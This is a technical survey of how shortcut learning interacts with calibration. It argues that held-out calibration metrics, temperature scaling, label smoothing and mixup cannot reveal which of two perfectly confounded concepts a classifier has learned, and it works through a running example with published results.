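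There may not be a single layer to monitor, either. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) compared networks trained on skewed and clean data and found that shortcut learning was spread throughout the network. Shallow layers contributed mostly by encoding the shortcut, and deep layers mostly by losing the intended feature. The details depended on the data set and architecture, so a threshold that worked for one network probably wouldn't work for another.

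### Training for equal margins

If growing margins cause the problem, a different loss might prevent it. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) take this approach in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. In their data, the intended feature always determines the label, and a shortcut ten times as large matches the label 90% of the time. The other 298 coordinates are noise.

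In one experiment, a linear model trained on 1,000 examples classified all of them correctly. Even after 50,000 passes through the data, it scored under 40% on a test in which the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time. The model could have used the intended feature alone, but it used the shortcut for most training examples and used the noise in the exceptions to memorise them.

Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin direction leads to this result when the exceptions are few and both the shortcut and the number of noise coordinates are large enough. With $d$ coordinates, fitting weights to the noise in an exception raises that example's margin by an amount proportional to $d$, but changes the margins of other examples by only about $\sqrt{d}$. Memorising the exceptions therefore takes only small weights, and so does using the shortcut, because the shortcut is large. Together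 they need smaller weights than the intended feature does. They argue that this explains why a network fails to learn the better feature later in training, which simplicity bias does not explain.

Their remedy is to make all margins equal instead of making the smallest one as large as possible. A model that relies on the shortcut has larger margins on ordinary examples than on exceptions, while a model that uses only the intended feature has the same margin on every example. They prove that a linear model with equal margins must use the intended feature alone if there are more examples than coordinates. They tested four losses that encourage equal margins by penalising any margin beyond a certain size, including spectral decoupling, the penalty on squared logits from *Gradient Starvation*.

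| Data set | Ordinary training | Spectral decoupling |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA (hair colour) | 72.8% | 81.4% |
| Waterbirds | 70.8% | 80.5% |
| CivilComments (toxicity) | 60.1% | 69.9% |

Each figure is a model's accuracy on the combination of label and shortcut it handled worst, averaged over two runs. The researchers chose the training settings using validation data with labelled shortcuts, but even without such labels, the new losses did better than ordinary training. High learning rates and strong weight decay seem to have a similar effect. The best ordinary run on CelebA used both, and its average loss stayed around 0.4, which corresponds to giving the correct label a probability of roughly 67%.

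All this depends on the exceptions. In the running example, every training example has the same margin whatever the weights are, so equal margins don't favor either feature. Puli and colleagues acknowledge that equal-margin solutions aren't unique in models with more parameters than examples, and that something else, such as weight decay, then has to determine which one training reaches. Here the smallest weights with a margin of $u$ are $(2u/5, u/5)$, which is the max-margin direction again, so the decoupled logit is still 3/5 of the training logit.

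The new losses do limit how confident the model becomes. If $u$ is 2.2, the linear model ends at 90% confidence on the training inputs and 79% on the decoupled one, and longer training doesn't change either number. But the same limit applies to every input like those in training, so it also lowers the model's confidence on a smiling face marked HAPPY.

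## Why calibration on held-out data cannot reveal the choice

A developer who suspects that a network is overconfident will usually check its calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, a calibrated classifier's 90% predictions are right 90% of the time. The check uses held-out data. If two concepts are perfectly confounded in that data, a network can get a perfect score whether it has learned the first concept, learned the second, or gives 50% to every input on which the two disagree.

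### Measuring calibration

Let $Z$ be the probability that a classifier gives to the label "happy", and let $Y$ be 1 if the label is "happy" and 0 if it is "sad". Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, call a classifier perfectly calibrated if

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z] = Z.$$

Among all images that receive the same probability, the share labelled "happy" then equals that probability. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average size of the gap:

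$$\mathrm{ECE} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\big|\mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z] - Z\big|\,\big].$$

A test set rarely contains many images with exactly the same predicted probability, so researchers sort the predictions into bins and compare averages within each bin. Many, as in *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026), use the confidence in the predicted label and compare it with accuracy. Suppose a classifier produces these results on 1,000 held-out images:

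| Confidence bin | Images | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 100 | 60% | 57% | 0.03 |
| 70–90% | 300 | 80% | 76% | 0.04 |
| 90–100% | 600 | 97% | 95% | 0.02 |

The ECE weights each gap by the fraction of images in its bin, which gives $0.1 \times 0.03 + 0.3 \times 0.04 + 0.6 \times 0.02 = 0.027$.

The measured ECE depends on the bins. The top bin might contain 300 images with 95% confidence and 97% accuracy, and 300 with 99% confidence and 93% accuracy. These gaps of 2 and 6 points run in opposite directions, so the bin as a whole would show a gap of only 2 points. *Conformal Prediction Assessment* (2026) therefore treats the binned figure as a diagnostic for comparing models, not as a certificate. According to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), no method can reliably estimate a squared version of the error from a finite sample without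 further assumptions. But under perfect confounding, even a developer who knew the exact ECE could not use it to determine which concept the model had learned.

A scoring rule gives each prediction its own score. The rule is proper if no forecast scores better on average than the true probability, and strictly proper if every other forecast scores worse on average. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) names two strictly proper rules, the log loss (the cross-entropy loss used in training) and the Brier score, based on squared differences between probabilities and outcomes. If the true probability is 90%, a forecast of 90% has an expected log loss of 0.33, compared with 0.36 for a forecast of 80% and 0.47 for a forecast of 99%.

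*Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (2023) cites a proof by Bröcker that any proper score splits into calibration error and refinement, which reflects how well the predictions separate the classes. Refinement matters because a classifier that gives every image 50% is useless, yet perfectly calibrated when both labels are equally common.

### Why every in-distribution measure comes out equal

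Let $P$ be the distribution that produces both the training and the held-out examples, and let $f$ and $g$ be two classifiers with $P(f(X) = g(X)) = 1$. Take any set $A$ of pairs, each made up of a prediction and a label. An example can put $(f(X), Y)$ inside $A$ and $(g(X), Y)$ outside it only if the two predictions differ, so

$$\big|P\big((f(X),Y) \in A\big) - P\big((g(X),Y) \in A\big)\big| \le P\big(f(X) \neq g(X)\big) = 0.$$

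The predictions of $f$ therefore have the same joint distribution with the labels as the predictions of $g$. Accuracy, log loss, Brier score and calibration error depend only on this distribution, so they are the same for both classifiers. On a finite held-out set, the two classifiers give identical predictions with probability one, so the estimates of these metrics are also identical, regardless of the choice of bins or the size of the set.

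In HappyFaces, two of the four combinations of expression and word have probability zero. The table shows the probability of "happy" from three possible classifiers:

| Expression | Word | Share of held-out images | Follows expression | Follows text | Doubts when they conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| smiling | HAPPY | 1/2 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| not smiling | SAD | 1/2 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| smiling | SAD | 0 | 99% | 1% | 50% |
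| not smiling | HAPPY | 0 | 1% | 99% | 50% |

All three classifiers get the same score on every in-distribution measure, so a developer who selects models by their held-out scores has no reason to prefer the one in the last column, even though only its output reflects the ambiguity.

The running example shows that a good calibration score can be misleading. At 99.9% training confidence, the linear model is right on every held-out input, so its calibration error is 0.001. Further training brings this error closer to zero while pushing the model's confidence on the decoupled input $(2,-1)$ towards 100%.

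The proof requires the two classifiers to give the same probabilities, not just the same labels. Weights $(2,0)$ and $(0,4)$ in the running example do this exactly. Real networks may not, because a network that relies on expressions would probably be less confident about faint smiles than one that reads printed words. The text-reading network could then score better on held-out data, but only because the word is clearer, which has nothing to do with what the labellers meant.

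Splitting the held-out data into groups doesn't help, because the same argument works if each pair also records the group. One concept has the same calibration error as the other among men, among women, in bright photographs and in dark ones. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (Kina and Petersen, 2026) mentions a stricter condition, multicalibration, which requires calibration in every group that a computation can identify. A computation can easily identify smiling faces marked SAD, but the held-out data contain none, so this group imposes no condition.

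*Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) notes that with enough data and suitable conditions, minimising the log loss or the Brier score, both strictly proper, recovers the true probability of each label given the input. But the training distribution defines no such probability for an input that never occurs, such as a smiling face marked SAD, so a model can assign any label probabilities to that input and still achieve a perfect score.

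### Conformal coverage

Conformal prediction outputs a set of labels instead of a single one. In a common version, the developer finds the highest cutoff such that the classifier gives the correct label at least that much probability on 95% of held-out examples. For a new input, the set contains every label whose probability is at or above the cutoff. If the new input is exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning that their order carries no information, the set contains the correct label about 95% of the time.

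Taylor and colleagues suggest that this detects ambiguity in a sense, because the predictor must usually output several labels for ambiguous inputs or its coverage will fall short. That holds only if ambiguous inputs are common enough to affect coverage. If the threshold is 8%, a label needs a probability of at least 92% to enter the set. On a smiling face marked SAD, the text reader in the table outputs only "sad" and the expression reader outputs only "happy", so neither set indicates ambiguity. Both classifiers also have the same coverage on held-out data. Even if decoupled inputs made up 4% of the data, a predictor could be wrong on all of them and still reach 95% coverage overall.

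Taylor and colleagues find conformal prediction insufficient for other reasons. It assumes exchangeability, which is only slightly weaker than assuming that all examples come independently from one distribution, and an error rate of 5% is too high where a single mistake could be serious.

### Noisy labels

Two concepts can be perfectly confounded even if the labels contain mistakes. Suppose the labeller records the opposite label on a random 10% of images. The expression and the word still agree on every image. A classifier that gives 90% probability to the label suggested by the word is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that uses the expression instead. Both have an expected log loss of 0.325, the lowest any classifier can reach on these data.

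But on a smiling face marked SAD, they assign 90% probability to opposite labels. The remaining 10% is the labeller's error rate, which is unrelated to the chance that the labeller had the other concept in mind. Gradient descent doesn't remove the preference either. With this much noise in the running example, loss is lowest at 90% confidence, and at that point both the one-layer and two-layer models still favour the strong feature on the decoupled input.

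A developer may care about calibration against the correct labels rather than the recorded ones. Hanada and Futami show how to estimate this when an annotator's error rates are known. Suppose the annotator records "happy" with probability $a$ when the correct label is "sad", and with probability $b$ when it is "happy". Replacing each recorded label $A$ by

$$\frac{A - a}{b - a}$$

gives a number whose average, for any given prediction, equals that of the correct label. With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.9$, a recorded frequency of 90% becomes 100%. Both classifiers above now have a calibration error of 0.1, because they give only 90% to a label that is always correct. The correction uses nothing but predictions and recorded labels, so it can't separate two classifiers whose predictions coincide.

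When the error rates are unknown, Hanada and Futami estimate them from several annotators' answers. But adding annotators would not expose the ambiguity, because one who labels by the face and another who labels by the word will agree on every image apart from random mistakes.

### When a few inputs are decoupled

Perfect confounding is an extreme case, so suppose instead that one input in a thousand is decoupled. The binned calibration error can also be written as

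$$\sum_{\ell} \left| \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (Y_i - Z_i)\,\mathbf{1}(Z_i \in B_\ell) \right|,$$

where $\mathbf{1}(Z_i \in B_\ell)$ is 1 if prediction $i$ falls into bin $B_\ell$ and 0 otherwise. Since $Y_i$ and $Z_i$ both lie between 0 and 1, each example contributes at most $1/n$ to the total. The decoupled inputs together therefore move the calibration error by at most 0.001, even if the classifier is wrong and completely confident on all of them. The classifier in the first table had an error of 0.027 from ordinary overconfidence alone.

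An effect of 0.001 is also very hard to measure. Hanada and Futami's bound on the estimation error shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/3}$ at best, as do existing bounds for clean labels, so making the bound ten times as tight takes a thousand times as many examples.

Log loss is more sensitive because it has no upper limit. At 99.9% confidence, the loss is 0.001 on a correct prediction and 6.9 on a wrong one. If a classifier is wrong only on the one input in a thousand that is decoupled, its average log loss rises from 0.001 to about 0.008, which a developer might well notice. But if the labels contain 10% noise and the classifier's confidence is 90%, the same failure raises the average only from 0.325 to 0.327.

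The held-out set may not contain any decoupled inputs in the first place. The chance that $n$ examples include none is $0.999^n$, which falls to 5% when

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}994.$$

A developer therefore needs about 3,000 held-out examples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one decoupled input, and about 15,700 for a 95% chance of seeing at least ten. Someone also has to recognise these inputs, and label noise makes that harder. If 10% of labels are wrong, 3,000 examples include about 300 mislabelled ones, and three confident errors on decoupled inputs would be easy to mistake for label errors.

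The search is much easier for a developer who already suspects a particular cue. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for testing text classifiers, selects training examples that contain the cue but have a label that contradicts it. It then checks whether the classifier still predicts the cue's usual label more often than it does when the cue is absent. If the cue and the label are perfectly confounded, no such examples exist.

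### Shortcuts in well-calibrated language models

A shortcut that is usually right can also make a model's errors harder to detect from its confidence. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on invented biographies in which a surname determined an attribute, such as birth city, with probability $\rho$, and the attribute was otherwise random. Several methods for detecting false answers from the model's confidence or internal activations worked well at $\rho = 0$, but most failed at $\rho = 0.9$.

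A well-calibrated model can still be confident when it is wrong. Suppose a model guesses strangers' birth cities from their surnames with 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but it is as confident in its wrong guesses as in its right ones.

Wang and colleagues found a similar decline when they tested two larger models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, on factual questions. They had no direct measure of the correlations these models had learned, so they used a proxy: how often the things named in the question and in the model's answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. This proxy may also reflect how well known those things are.

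Bihani and Rayz (2024), in *The Reliability Paradox*, report that better-calibrated language models tend to rely more on shortcuts. They fine-tuned five models on eight text-classification tasks. On a task about grammatical acceptability, BERT relied most on shortcuts (67% of its predictions) and had the lowest calibration error (0.11). On a task about types of question, BERT again relied most on shortcuts (97%) but had by far the highest calibration error (0.39). Their measure also counts words like "awesome" as shortcuts for positive sentiment, although such words are good evidence of it. The results therefore don't establish that better calibration generally goes with more reliance on shortcuts, but some models did have low calibration error while relying heavily on what Bihani and Rayz count as shortcuts.

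### Calibration across several environments

Calibration can reveal more when the data come from several environments, such as different hospitals. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of patients to whom a classifier assigns a 90% probability of illness. If 85% of them are ill in one hospital and 95% in another, the classifier may be relying on a feature whose relationship with illness varies between hospitals.

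Suppose a digit's shape matches its label 75% of the time in two environments, while its colour matches 80% of the time in the first and 90% in the second. A classifier that follows shape with 75% confidence is calibrated in both. A classifier that follows only colour can't be calibrated in both at any fixed confidence. For example, 85% is too high for the first environment and too low for the second. If the labels are balanced, a classifier that always outputs 50% is also calibrated in both, so a test of calibration across environments must also measure accuracy.

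Wald and colleagues prove a more general result for linear classifiers. In their model, the features have Gaussian distributions given the label, and label frequencies are the same in every environment. Some features behave the same way everywhere, while the means and covariances of $d_{\mathrm{sp}}$ spurious features vary between environments. If a classifier is calibrated in each of more than $2d_{\mathrm{sp}}$ environments in general position, its weights on all the spurious features are zero. General position means, roughly, that the environments differ in enough independent ways, and almost all collections of environments satisfy it.

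With 100 spurious features, the theorem requires at least 201 environments. If the spurious features are uncorrelated given the label and have the same variance within each environment, $d_{\mathrm{sp}} + 2$ environments are enough, or 102 in this example.

Suppose there is one spurious feature. In environment $i$, its mean is $\mu_i$ for one class and $-\mu_i$ for the other, and its variance is $\sigma_i^2$. A classifier that gives this feature a nonzero weight can be calibrated in every environment only if all the points $(\sigma_i^2, \mu_i)$ lie on one straight line. Two points usually allow such a line, but a third will almost never fall on it.

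The theorem also requires every covariance matrix to be positive definite, so the label does not completely fix any combination of features. With Gaussian features, any environment can then produce examples in which a spurious feature points to the wrong class. Under perfect confounding, the word on a HappyFaces image always matches the expression, so no such examples occur. Even if a developer collected images from 200 cities, the two concepts would have equal calibration errors in every city if the word matched the expression in all of them.

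Wald and colleagues found that the idea works in practice when environments do differ. They trained 300 models on coloured digits, with a different link between colour and label in each training environment. Models with lower average calibration error on held-out data from those environments tended to be more accurate on a test set in which the link was reversed (correlation −0.92). In another experiment, they fine-tuned the top layers of a tumour detector with a penalty on the calibration error in each hospital. Accuracy at an unseen hospital rose from 66.7% to 75.8%, averaged over four runs. Wald and colleagues regard their theorem as motivation for the method rather than a full justification, because it covers only linear models with unlimited data.

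### Calibration within shortcut groups

Kina and Petersen also treat shortcut learning as a calibration problem, but they divide the data by the shortcut. Their classifiers detect pneumothorax in chest X-rays, and the shortcut is a chest drain. In the training data, 75% of patients with the disease have a drain, compared with 25% of those without the disease. If both classes are equally common, 75% of patients with a drain have the disease, compared with 25% of those without a drain.

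Ordinary training tends to calibrate a classifier separately for patients with and without a drain, so its predictions reflect the disease rate in each group. The classifier would therefore look well calibrated on held-out data with the same proportions. On a balanced test set, where half of each group has the disease, it overestimates the probability of disease in patients with a drain and underestimates it in the others.

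Kina and Petersen correct this by adjusting both groups to the same disease rate. Moving a probability $r$ from a group's disease rate $\pi_g$ to a common rate $\pi^*$ multiplies its odds by a constant factor. The new probability $r'$ satisfies

$$\frac{r'}{1-r'} = \frac{r}{1-r} \cdot \frac{\pi^*/(1-\pi^*)}{\pi_g/(1-\pi_g)}.$$

With a common rate of 50%, a prediction of 90% for a patient with a drain and a prediction of 50% for a patient without one both become 75%. The practical version fits a separate correction for each group on validation data, giving each class equal weight.

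They measured the effect by AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. When the diseased patients had no drain and the healthy ones did, the correction raised the AUROC of a standard image network from 0.23 to 0.73. In the reverse case, where the drain predicted the disease correctly, the correction lowered it from nearly 1 to 0.73. The test set had only 100 images, though the researchers repeated the training ten times. The network had evidently kept some information about the disease despite relying on the drain.

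The method requires someone to identify the shortcut in advance and record whether each patient, including new ones, has a drain. It also needs both diseased and healthy patients in each group. If every patient with a drain had the disease, $\pi_g$ would be 1, and the formula would divide by zero.

Developers can sometimes create the missing combinations themselves. *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (2026), which concerns systems that detect faked speech, argues that diagnosing a shortcut requires changing it in a controlled way while leaving the genuine signal intact. For HappyFaces, a developer could replace the word on a photograph of a smiling person. The classifier's answer would indicate which concept it uses, even without a label for the altered image. However, the developer would first have to suspect that the word mattered.

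## Why temperature scaling, label smoothing and mixup do not signal the ambiguity

Temperature scaling, label smoothing and mixup are standard ways to lower an overconfident classifier's confidence. Temperature scaling rescales the logits after training, while the other two soften the labels during training. All three often improve calibration. To signal concept ambiguity, however, a network would have to be less confident about a smiling face marked SAD than about one marked HAPPY, and these methods mostly lower its confidence in both cases.

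### Dividing every logit by the same number

Temperature scaling divides all of a network's logits by one positive number $T$, the temperature. With two classes, the probability of label $+1$ becomes

$$p_T(+1 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z/T}}.$$

A temperature above 1 moves every probability towards 50%, and a temperature below 1 moves it towards 0% or 100%. Neither changes the predicted label. Developers keep the trained weights fixed and choose the temperature $T$ that gives the lowest log loss on held-out data.

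Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, trace temperature scaling to the statistician David Cox, who used such a parameter in 1958 to test whether probabilities were calibrated. It became popular in deep learning through Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, who wanted to correct overconfidence in large, accurate networks. One network with 110 layers had a calibration error of 16.5% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Temperature scaling reduced the error to 1.3%. A more flexible correction, with a separate weight for every pair of classes, raised the error from 16.5% to 25.5% because it overfitted the held-out data.

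Guo and colleagues assume that training, held-out and test data come from the same distribution, so their results don't cover decoupled inputs. In the running example, the two-layer model has 99.9% confidence on the training inputs. Scaling with $T = 2$ lowers its confidence to 96.9% on both the training inputs and the decoupled input $(2,-1)$. Lowering its confidence on the decoupled input to 55% would require a temperature of about 34, which would also lower its confidence on the training inputs to 55%. At $T = 2$, the linear model has 96.9% confidence on the training inputs and 88.8% on the decoupled input, but its logits on these inputs already differed before scaling.

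With two classes, temperature scaling cannot change which of two inputs has the higher confidence, so a developer who sends the least confident 5% of images to a human will send the same images as before. With more classes, the order can change. Suppose one input has logits of 1, 0 and a very low number, and another has logits of 1.8, 0 and 0. Their confidences are 73% and 75% at $T = 1$, but 62% and 55% at $T = 2$. The second input loses more confidence because it has two competing labels instead of one, and this does not depend on whether its features conflict.

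The fitted value of $T$ doesn't indicate ambiguity either. Two networks that give the same outputs on all held-out inputs get the same temperature, even if they follow different concepts. Mattei and Loureiro also prove that if the network classifies every held-out example correctly, the loss keeps falling as $T$ approaches zero, so temperature scaling makes the network more confident. In the running example, a temperature of 1/2 raises the linear model's confidence on the decoupled input from 98.4% to 99.97%.

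A perfect held-out score has two possible explanations. The inputs may determine the labels, in which case the network was not confident enough, or the held-out set may be too small. With perfect confounding and no label noise, the first explanation applies, so sharpening the predictions is correct for inputs like those in training. A developer can forbid temperatures below 1, but that only leaves the network as confident as it was.

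Any other correction that uses only the logit has the same limitation. The linear model gives $(2,-1)$ and the unambiguous input $(1.2, 0.6)$ the same logit, so the correction must give both the same confidence. Some researchers train a second network to choose a temperature for each input. That network could give the two inputs different temperatures, but the held-out data it learns from contain no input like $(2,-1)$.

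### Temperature scaling under shift and overlap

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested whether calibration on held-out data carries over to other data. They compared temperature scaling with several other methods on images, text and advertising data. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they distorted the test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, each at five strengths.

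The temperature-scaled networks were well calibrated under mild distortion, but their calibration error rose considerably as the distortion grew stronger. They still did better than uncorrected networks. Ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks, did better than temperature-scaled networks under strong distortion. On handwritten digits rotated or shifted sideways, nearly every other method had a better Brier score than temperature scaling. The main exception was ordinary training.

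These distortions test how a model responds to novel inputs, not to concept ambiguity. The results still show that a temperature fitted to one distribution can be wrong for another.

Temperature scaling has another limitation, even without a shift. Chidambaram and Ge (2023), in *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps*, study classes that overlap, so that the same kind of input occurs with two different labels. In their simplest example, the classes come in pairs that occupy overlapping intervals on a line. Within an overlap, the correct probabilities are 50% for each of the two classes and zero for the others. A network that has memorised its training labels is almost certain of one class at most of these points. Raising the temperature spreads the probability over all $k$ classes instead of the two relevant ones.

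Chidambaram and Ge prove that, for this reason, such a network does no better than random guessing as the number of classes grows, even with the best possible temperature, chosen using the true probabilities. The theorem assumes that the network's logits change little close to each training point. In experiments, they made classes overlap by giving some images the label of a partner class. With half the labels in a class changed, temperature-scaled networks had an average log loss of 5.95 on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.77 for networks trained with mixup. Without the changed labels, mixup still had the lower loss, 0.82 compared with 2.01.

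This kind of uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning that more data can't remove it, because the input doesn't determine the label. Where classes overlap, the data contain both labels, so a learner has evidence that it should be unsure, but the data contain no labels for a smiling face with "SAD" written on it.

### Softening the labels

Label smoothing changes the targets during training. If there are $K$ classes and $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, the network trains on

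$$y_k^{\mathrm{LS}} = (1-\alpha)\,y_k + \frac{\alpha}{K},$$

where $\alpha$ is a small number that the developer chooses. Developers first used the method to make image classifiers more accurate. With two classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, the target for the correct label is 95% instead of 100%.

Label smoothing removes the pressure for logits to grow without limit. In the running example, the smoothed loss is lowest when the margin is $\ln 19 \approx 2.94$, and training converges there. The linear model then gives the decoupled input a confidence of about 85%, and the two-layer model gives it 94.9%.

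The linear model's drop from 95% to 85% reflects only the 2:1 ratio of its weights, which smoothing leaves unchanged, and is not a response to the conflict. An ordinary linear model that stops training at 95% also gives the decoupled input 85%, and the smoothed model gives 85% to the input $(1.2, 0.6)$, on which the features agree. The two-layer model has learned a ratio of about 121:1, so its confidence hardly drops.

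Label smoothing doesn't favour a model that is less certain about the decoupled input $(2,-1)$. Weights of $(1.47, 0)$ and $(0, 2.94)$ both reach the lowest possible loss, but they assign 95% probability to opposite labels on that input.

Label smoothing can also raise confidence on the decoupled input. Suppose a linear model starts with weights $(0, 4)$, as a pretrained network might if it already relied on the weak feature. Its confidence is 98% on both the training inputs and the decoupled input $(2,-1)$, where it predicts $-1$. Since the target is 95%, training subtracts a multiple of $(2,1)$ from the weights until the training confidence falls to that level. The weights end at about $(-0.42, 3.79)$, which raises confidence on the decoupled input to 99%. Training with ordinary labels would eventually have switched the model to the strong feature, but training with smoothed labels stops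 before the switch, so the starting weights determine which concept the model follows.

### What label smoothing does to confidence in practice

*When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) found that label smoothing improved calibration about as much as temperature scaling on two of three tasks and somewhat less on the third.

| Task | Ordinary training | Temperature scaling | Label smoothing |
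|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.150 | 0.021 | 0.024 |
| ImageNet | 0.071 | 0.022 | 0.035 |
| English–German translation | 0.056 | 0.018 | 0.019 |

*On Mixup Training* (Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues, 2019) reports that label smoothing with $\alpha = 0.1$ raised the expected calibration error of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, already low at 0.023, to 0.089. A fixed smoothed target can make an accurate network underconfident.

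Müller and colleagues also found that label smoothing removes information from the logits. Without smoothing, a network's logits reflect how much a particular picture resembles each of the other classes. Smoothing encourages the network to keep the correct logit a fixed distance above all the others, which largely erases differences in resemblance between pictures of the same class.

The loss of information appeared in an experiment that used one network's outputs to train a second, smaller network on handwritten digits. A first network trained with label smoothing made fewer errors than one trained without it (0.59% compared with 0.67%), but a second network trained on its outputs made more (0.91% compared with 0.74%). If an ordinary network's logits contain some trace of a neglected feature, label smoothing could weaken that trace too, though this experiment doesn't test that.

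In selective classification, a system can use its confidence to decide which inputs to pass to a human. This depends on how the inputs rank by confidence, and good calibration doesn't guarantee a good ranking. If label smoothing lowers confidence on correct and incorrect predictions alike, calibration may improve while the errors remain just as hard to identify.

Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, found that label smoothing worsens the ranking of predictions by confidence. They trained a ResNet-50 and a Vision Transformer on ImageNet, and another network to label every pixel in street scenes. They trained several versions of each, varying only the strength of smoothing. To keep the error rate on accepted ImageNet predictions to at most 1%, the smoothed networks had to reject almost every prediction. In one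 street scene, a smoothed network was highly confident that part of a pavement was road, while a network trained without smoothing made the same mistake with much less confidence.

They explain this through the gradient on the largest logit. Compared with ordinary training, smoothing adds

$$\alpha\left(P - \frac{1}{K}\right)$$

to this gradient, where $P$ is the true probability of the label that the network currently predicts. A positive value pushes the logit down. With two classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, the extra term is 0.05 when the prediction is certainly right, zero when it is right half the time, and $-0.05$ when it is certainly wrong. Smoothing therefore holds back correct predictions more than incorrect ones, which gives the errors a relatively higher confidence.

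The effect was larger when Xia and colleagues added about 51,000 sketches of the same kinds of object to 40,000 ordinary test photographs. They looked at the 10% of images on which a ResNet-50 was most confident. With ordinary training, these included 1,148 sketches, and the network misclassified 6.4% of them. With $\alpha = 0.1$, they included 1,666 sketches, and the error rate on the sketches was 17.8%. With $\alpha = 0.3$, it was 27.4%. Like the distorted photographs, the sketches test how the network responds to novelty.

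Xia and colleagues largely repaired the ranking for smoothed networks by subtracting each image's average logit from its logits, then dividing by a measure of their overall size. This doesn't work for a two-class problem like HappyFaces. With two classes, the subtraction leaves a pair of the form $(a, -a)$, and dividing the larger number by the size of the pair gives the same result for every image.

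### Blending pairs of examples

Mixup trains a network on blends of two examples. It picks examples $i$ and $j$ at random, draws a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and computes

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j.$$

Developers adopted mixup to get more varied training data and so improve accuracy. Thulasidasan and colleagues found that it also improves calibration. On CIFAR-100, for example, it reduced one network's calibration error from 0.049 to 0.035, although stronger blending raised the error to 0.091. When they blended the images but gave each blend the label of the nearer example, the benefit disappeared, so the improvement seems to depend on the softened labels and not just on the extra images.

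In the running example, a blend of $(2,1)$ and $(-2,-1)$ is

$$(2\lambda - 1)\,(2, 1),$$

which always lies on the line through the two training inputs. The first feature is still exactly twice the second. For HappyFaces, blending a smiling face marked HAPPY with an unsmiling face marked SAD in the proportion 70:30 superimposes the two faces and the two words in the same proportion. The label is then 70% "happy", which is equally consistent with the expression and the text.

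Mixup trains the model to be less confident on faint inputs. If $\lambda$ is drawn uniformly from $[0,1]$ and each example's partner is chosen at random, the linear model's loss is lowest at about 97% confidence on the training inputs. Its confidence on $(2,-1)$ is then about 89%, the same as on the faint but unambiguous input $(1.2, 0.6)$. The two-layer model is about 97% confident on both the training and the decoupled inputs. Because every blend keeps the features in the ratio 2:1, mixup changes how far the weights move along their training path but not the path itself.

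Blending more examples at once doesn't help. Chidambaram and Ge point out that the lines between pairs of examples cover practically none of a space with two or more dimensions, so for their proofs they blend $d+1$ examples in a space of $d$ dimensions. With two features, this means three examples, which normally form a triangle that the blends can fill. But under the perfect confounding of the running example, all three examples lie on the same line, and so do their blends.

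When the confounded features have boundaries of different shapes, mixup can produce decoupled inputs and label them. In Shah and colleagues' data with a linear and a slab coordinate, for example, $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ belong to the same class, and blending them equally gives $(1, 0)$. Mixup assigns this blend to the same class with certainty, but the slab rule would put it in the other class, whose slab coordinate is 0. Mixup thus favours the linear rule without any information about which rule the labeller meant.

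Thulasidasan and colleagues describe a related problem, in which a blend coincides with a real example but gets a different label. They think this causes underconfidence when the blending is strong. In the slab data, the colliding blend isn't in the training set, so no training example contradicts its label.

They also tested whether confidence could separate familiar from unfamiliar images. They trained networks on STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, then showed them objects from other classes and images of random noise. The table gives the AUROC, which here is the chance that a familiar image gets higher confidence than an unfamiliar one.

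| Method | Unfamiliar objects | Random noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Mixup | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.56 | 0.54 |

Mixup was much better than ordinary training at identifying noise but only slightly better at identifying unfamiliar real objects. Thulasidasan and colleagues attribute temperature scaling's poor result to lower confidence on both familiar and unfamiliar images. That can't be the whole explanation, because AUROC depends only on how the images rank by confidence. Temperature scaling could change that ranking and lower the AUROC because there were ten classes. With two classes, it would have left both unchanged.

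Even a good score on this test would only show that mixup detects novelty, not concept ambiguity.

### Cutting and pasting instead of blending

CutMix is a variant of mixup that cuts a rectangle out of one image and pastes it into another at the same position. If the first image keeps a share $a$ of the area, the new label is $a\,y_i + (1-a)\,y_j$. Unlike an ordinary blend, CutMix can separate two confounded features. For example, a rectangle that covers only the word can put SAD on a smiling face.

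In the running example, suppose the two features occupy separate regions of an image and the region for $x_1$ covers a share $a$ of the area. Replacing the other region produces the decoupled input $(2,-1)$, with a target of $a$ for the label $+1$. If the regions are equally large, the target is 50%. A linear model can meet this target with weights in the ratio 1:2, because the two contributions then cancel on $(2,-1)$ but add up on the training inputs. The model can be arbitrarily confident on $(2,1)$ and still give the decoupled input 50%, as it should to signal the ambiguity.

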